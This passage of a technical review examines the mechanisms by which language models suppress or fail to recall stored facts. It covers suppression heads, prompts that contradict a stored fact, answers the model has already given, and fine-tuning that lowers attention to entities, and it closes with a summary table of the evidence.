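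To find the parts responsible, they split the final vector into 1,057 components: the outputs of 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, plus the original embedding. They then patched a component's output from the run in which they forbade the right answer into the run in which they forbade a wrong word. With all the other outputs unchanged, they measured

effect = log odds of the right answer after the swap − log odds before the swap

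Swapping the 35 most important components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) suppressed the right answer as strongly as swapping all 1,057. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 components, respectively. No single head dominates, and the most important one, L18H9, reduces the odds of the right answer by a factor of only about 2.3 by itself.

The top ten heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the remaining heads. Their value and output matrices also tend to lower the logit of whatever word they attend to. Both findings are good evidence that the heads mainly suppress the answer. The model's replacement answers are consistent with this, since it usually gave the word that would have ranked next after the right answer and its close variants, such as "Tennis" after "Football" and "Futbol".

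The heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it was a wrong one, so the instruction alone can't determine where at least some of them attend. One explanation is that the fact still reaches the final position, where it helps these heads attend to the word they suppress.

The heads vary a lot in how much they attend to the forbidden word. L31H27, which ranks twelfth, gives it only 0.04% of its attention, so it must contribute in another way. It could read less from the entity, but Wang and colleagues did not measure attention to the entity. They could not fully explain the attention of any suppressing head.

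They did find a prompt that accidentally triggers the suppression. One of the heads, L27H29, tends to attend to "California" even when the word is allowed. When they forbade only the irrelevant word "floor", the model completed the sentence about the bridge with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they also described the assistant in the instructions as "from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

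Restoring the output of the top suppressing head raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding the top four MLPs to 94.3%. So the model had kept the fact, but these components pushed down the logit for "California". One would also expect the answer "San Francisco" if information about the bridge still arrived, although the added words may have made that city more likely too. The same trick worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers didn't find a version that worked on the largest one.

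### A prompt that contradicts the fact

A false statement in the prompt can also keep a model from giving a fact it has stored. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave almost 63,000 prompts.

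Memory heads raised the logit of the stored answer (Warsaw) relative to that of the prompt's answer (London), and in-context heads did the opposite. When the value vectors of one memory head in Pythia 1.4B, L15H7, were multiplied by −0.7, the model gave the prompt's answer 88% of the time and the stored answer 4% of the time.

The minus sign makes this intervention stronger than any gate. If the head normally adds 3.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", it now subtracts 2.1. A completely closed gate would only remove the 3.0, because an attention weight can't fall below 0. The experiment shows that one head can strongly influence which answer the model gives, but not that the model resolves the conflict by attending less to "Poland". In the unmodified model, the in-context heads may simply raise the logit of "London" above that of "Warsaw" while the fact is still recalled at full strength.

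Making the model prefer the stored answer was harder. The effects of these heads did not generalise well beyond capitals, possibly because the memory head mainly promoted geographic information.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural experiments on 31 models but did not retest the scaling of heads. As in the original study, models generally gave the stored answer more often if they were larger or if the question was about a more common country, although a country's frequency made no difference in the two largest Qwen3 models. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the stored answer by 80 percentage points or more. A head's importance in one prompt format may therefore be a poor guide to its importance in another.

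When tested without the contradiction, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors in the dataset correctly. So when these models repeat a false author from the prompt, they aren't suppressing a fact they could otherwise recall.

#### Whether heads suppress falsehoods or copies

Ortu and colleagues proposed that the heads that favour stored facts suppress false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* examines whether these heads instead suppress any word the model is about to copy, as the negative heads in *Copy Suppression* do.

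In one experiment, each prompt contained a false statement followed by the same sentence with its last word missing, as in "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Increasing the attention that two GPT-2 heads, L10H7 and L11H10, gave to the false word tenfold raised the number of correct answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. More attention to the false word made the model less likely to repeat it, so these heads suppress the word they attend to.

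The researchers then replaced the falsehood in the prompt with the truth. Strengthening the heads tenfold reduced correct answers to less than 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. It should have done little harm if the heads suppressed only falsehoods, so this is strong evidence that they suppress copied words in general, at least when amplified this much. The same heads can therefore favour a stored fact in one prompt and hold it back in another, depending on which word the prompt contains.

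The large gain in GPT-2 also overstates how much stored knowledge the intervention released. In 62% of the prompts, the entity's name contained the right answer, so the model could copy it. With the tenfold increase, GPT-2 answered 71% of those prompts correctly, but only 23% of the others.

#### The dispute over memory heads and context heads

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* also reports that heads L18H10 and L24H5 in Pythia 6.9B favoured the stored answer for some categories of fact and the prompt's answer for others. Their effects nearly cancelled out when averaged over all categories, so a search for important heads could easily miss them.

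*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) attributes the conflict between a model's memory and its context to separate memory heads and context heads in later layers. Removing heads of one kind makes the model rely more on the other source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that this separation does not hold when the prompts vary.

In Gemma 2B, the effect of removing some attention heads depends on whether the prompt contains a single false sentence or a longer, coherent passage supporting the same false answer. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence, two had the opposite effect when removed after a coherent passage. For example, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability by 0.13 after a single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after a coherent passage.

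Intervening on more of the helpful components did not always help more. With coherent passages, the probability of the stored answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 when the researchers intervened on the three most helpful components, but only to 0.14 when they intervened on the top ten. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both kinds of information, and that a head's contribution depends on the output of earlier layers.

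The two accounts can be reconciled, because removing selected heads can work well for one type of prompt even if those heads have no fixed role. But the results from Gemma 2B make it unlikely that memory heads and context heads are two separate sets. They also suggest that a recognition gate found with one prompt format should be tested with others, because the same head might read from the name for a different purpose in those formats.

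### An answer the model has already given

When a model lists three French cities, it has to avoid naming Paris twice. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, considered two ways it could do this. Heads could change where they attend so that the model never retrieves Paris again, which would resemble a selective gate. Or the model could retrieve all the cities each time and then suppress the ones it has already listed.

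One study asked chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to name three of a country's cities, an artist's songs or an actor's films, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. To measure what attention contributed, it summed what the heads in a layer copied from a chosen word and projected the total onto the vocabulary.

The results favour the second mechanism. In the middle layers, attention carries information from the entity's name to the final position, where MLPs raise the logits of all three answers, including any the model has already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to those answers, the late MLPs lowered their logits less, so these late MLPs seem to amplify the suppression.

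The model still relies on the entity's name after giving its first answer. The researchers added noise to the name when the model was about to give its second answer, then restored the original attention or MLP outputs at selected positions. At its peak, this restoration changed the answer's probability by about 0.55 or more. The result doesn't rule out a smaller drop in attention to the name.

Attention to an earlier answer, such as "Paris", suppresses that answer and also leads the MLPs to raise the logits of cities that the model has not yet listed. Blocking this attention therefore removes both the suppression of that answer and some support for the next one.

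Yan and Jia also find that heads that often promote answers tend to often suppress answers too, and suggest that the two tasks may not be independent. This finding is weaker evidence than their other results. They counted a head as promoting or suppressing a word if its effect was more than one standard deviation above or below the average in its layer. A head with large outputs will cross both thresholds more often than one with small outputs, even if it has no special role in either task.

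### Fine-tuning that teaches the model to ignore the entity

The case most like a recognition gate results from fine-tuning. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that fine-tuning a model on little-known facts can make it pay less attention to entities and answer from the question instead. This can happen even if every fine-tuning fact is true and the model saw them all in pretraining.

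Their proof uses a model with one layer and one attention head. The prompt has only two tokens, one for the entity and one for the question. With *w* for the attention weight on the entity, the model's scores for the possible answers are

scores = *w* × (scores from the entity) + (1 − *w*) × (scores from the question)

The value matrix determines the two lists of scores. Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience as the score that the entity gives its correct answer. They prove that a model can answer every question correctly with equal attention to both tokens, yet get some wrong if the attention changes while the stored facts stay the same.

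Suppose a question about someone's occupation gives "actor" a score of 2 and "painter" a score of 0. A well-known painter's name gives "painter" a score of 6, and an obscure painter's name gives it 3. Neither name adds to the score for "actor".

| Attention to the entity | "painter", well-known | "painter", obscure | "actor", from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

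An equal fall in attention for both painters makes the model call the obscure one an actor, but it still identifies the well-known one as a painter. In the proof, an error occurs once *w* falls to a constant divided by the fact's salience, so less salient facts fail first. Someone who saw only these errors could mistake them for the effect of a gate that closes on unfamiliar names.

The second part of the proof explains why training would lower *w*. Each update shifts attention towards the token that was more useful for predicting the correct answer. If there are only two possible answers and *p* is the probability the model gives the correct one, then

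usefulness of a token = (1 − *p*) × (its score for the correct answer − its score for the wrong answer)

Suppose the model is fine-tuned on an obscure actor whose name gives "actor" a score of 0.5. The question token gives "actor" a score of 2, so it is more useful than the name, and the update lowers attention to the name. If the actor is famous and the name gives "actor" a score of 5, the update raises attention to the name. Part of each update changes the attention score of the question token, which appears in every prompt of this type. Fine-tuning on obscure actors therefore lowers attention to all entities in prompts with that question, including painters the model never saw during fine-tuning.

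Ghosal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always the USA, soccer and actor, respectively. They trained on either the more popular or the less popular half of the entities, then asked questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the less popular half. In Llama 7B, attention to the entity was also clearly lower after training on the less popular half. The gap in accuracy was small for the most popular test entities and grew as less popular ones were included, as the proof predicts.

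This is good evidence that the choice of training facts affects both attention and recall. It is weaker evidence that attention causes the difference in recall in large models, because the researchers didn't restore attention and check whether the models then recalled the facts. Both forms of fine-tuning improved on the model's original 20.1%, so training on obscure entities limited the improvement rather than lowering recall.

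Later experiments with new facts show a similar pattern. Dang and colleagues found that attention to entities declined gradually as the share of unknown facts in the training data increased. The decline was sharper when they removed the known facts from the training data, which fits the prediction that well-known facts counteract the shift. However, lower average attention did not always mean lower accuracy.

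Learning new facts can also damage a model's recall of facts it already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned new ones, but stayed stable when it trained only on known facts. This comparison shows that the new facts caused the drop, but not whether they changed attention or the stored content.

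### How recognition compares

Models can evidently withhold facts for many reasons, but in these studies they usually don't do it by lowering attention to the entity. The heads that respond to forbidden and repeated answers mostly attend to those words and make the model less likely to output them. A prompt that contradicts a stored fact can also make a rival answer more likely than the stored one. Fine-tuning on little-known facts does seem to reduce attention to the entity, but the reduction depends on the type of question, whereas a gate based on recognizing the entity would depend on the name.

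The same training pressure might still produce a recognition gate. In Ghosal and colleagues' proof, the vectors for different entities are at right angles, so unfamiliar names share nothing that attention could use. In a real model, the vectors for unfamiliar names may share a direction for unfamiliarity. Updates that lower attention to one unfamiliar name could then lower it to others and leave familiar names mostly unaffected. Ghosal and colleagues did not test this inference from their proof.

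| Trigger | Site of action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction forbids the answer | Heads read the forbidden word and write against it | Wang and colleagues reproduced the suppression with 35 components but did not measure attention to the entity |
| The prompt contradicts the fact | Some heads promote the prompt's answer, and others write against copied words | Scaling heads changes the answer, but Li and colleagues found that their roles vary with the prompt |
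| The model has already given the answer | Late heads read earlier answers and write against them, and MLPs amplify the effect | Yan and Jia projected head outputs onto the vocabulary and blocked attention to earlier answers |
| Fine-tuning on little-known facts | The question draws attention away from all entities | Ghosal and colleagues proved this for one layer and found lower attention and accuracy in larger models, but did not restore attention |
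| The entity is unfamiliar | Extraction heads read less from the name, probably because of its key | Ferrando and colleagues changed attention by steering in three models but did not measure whether this blocked the correct fact |
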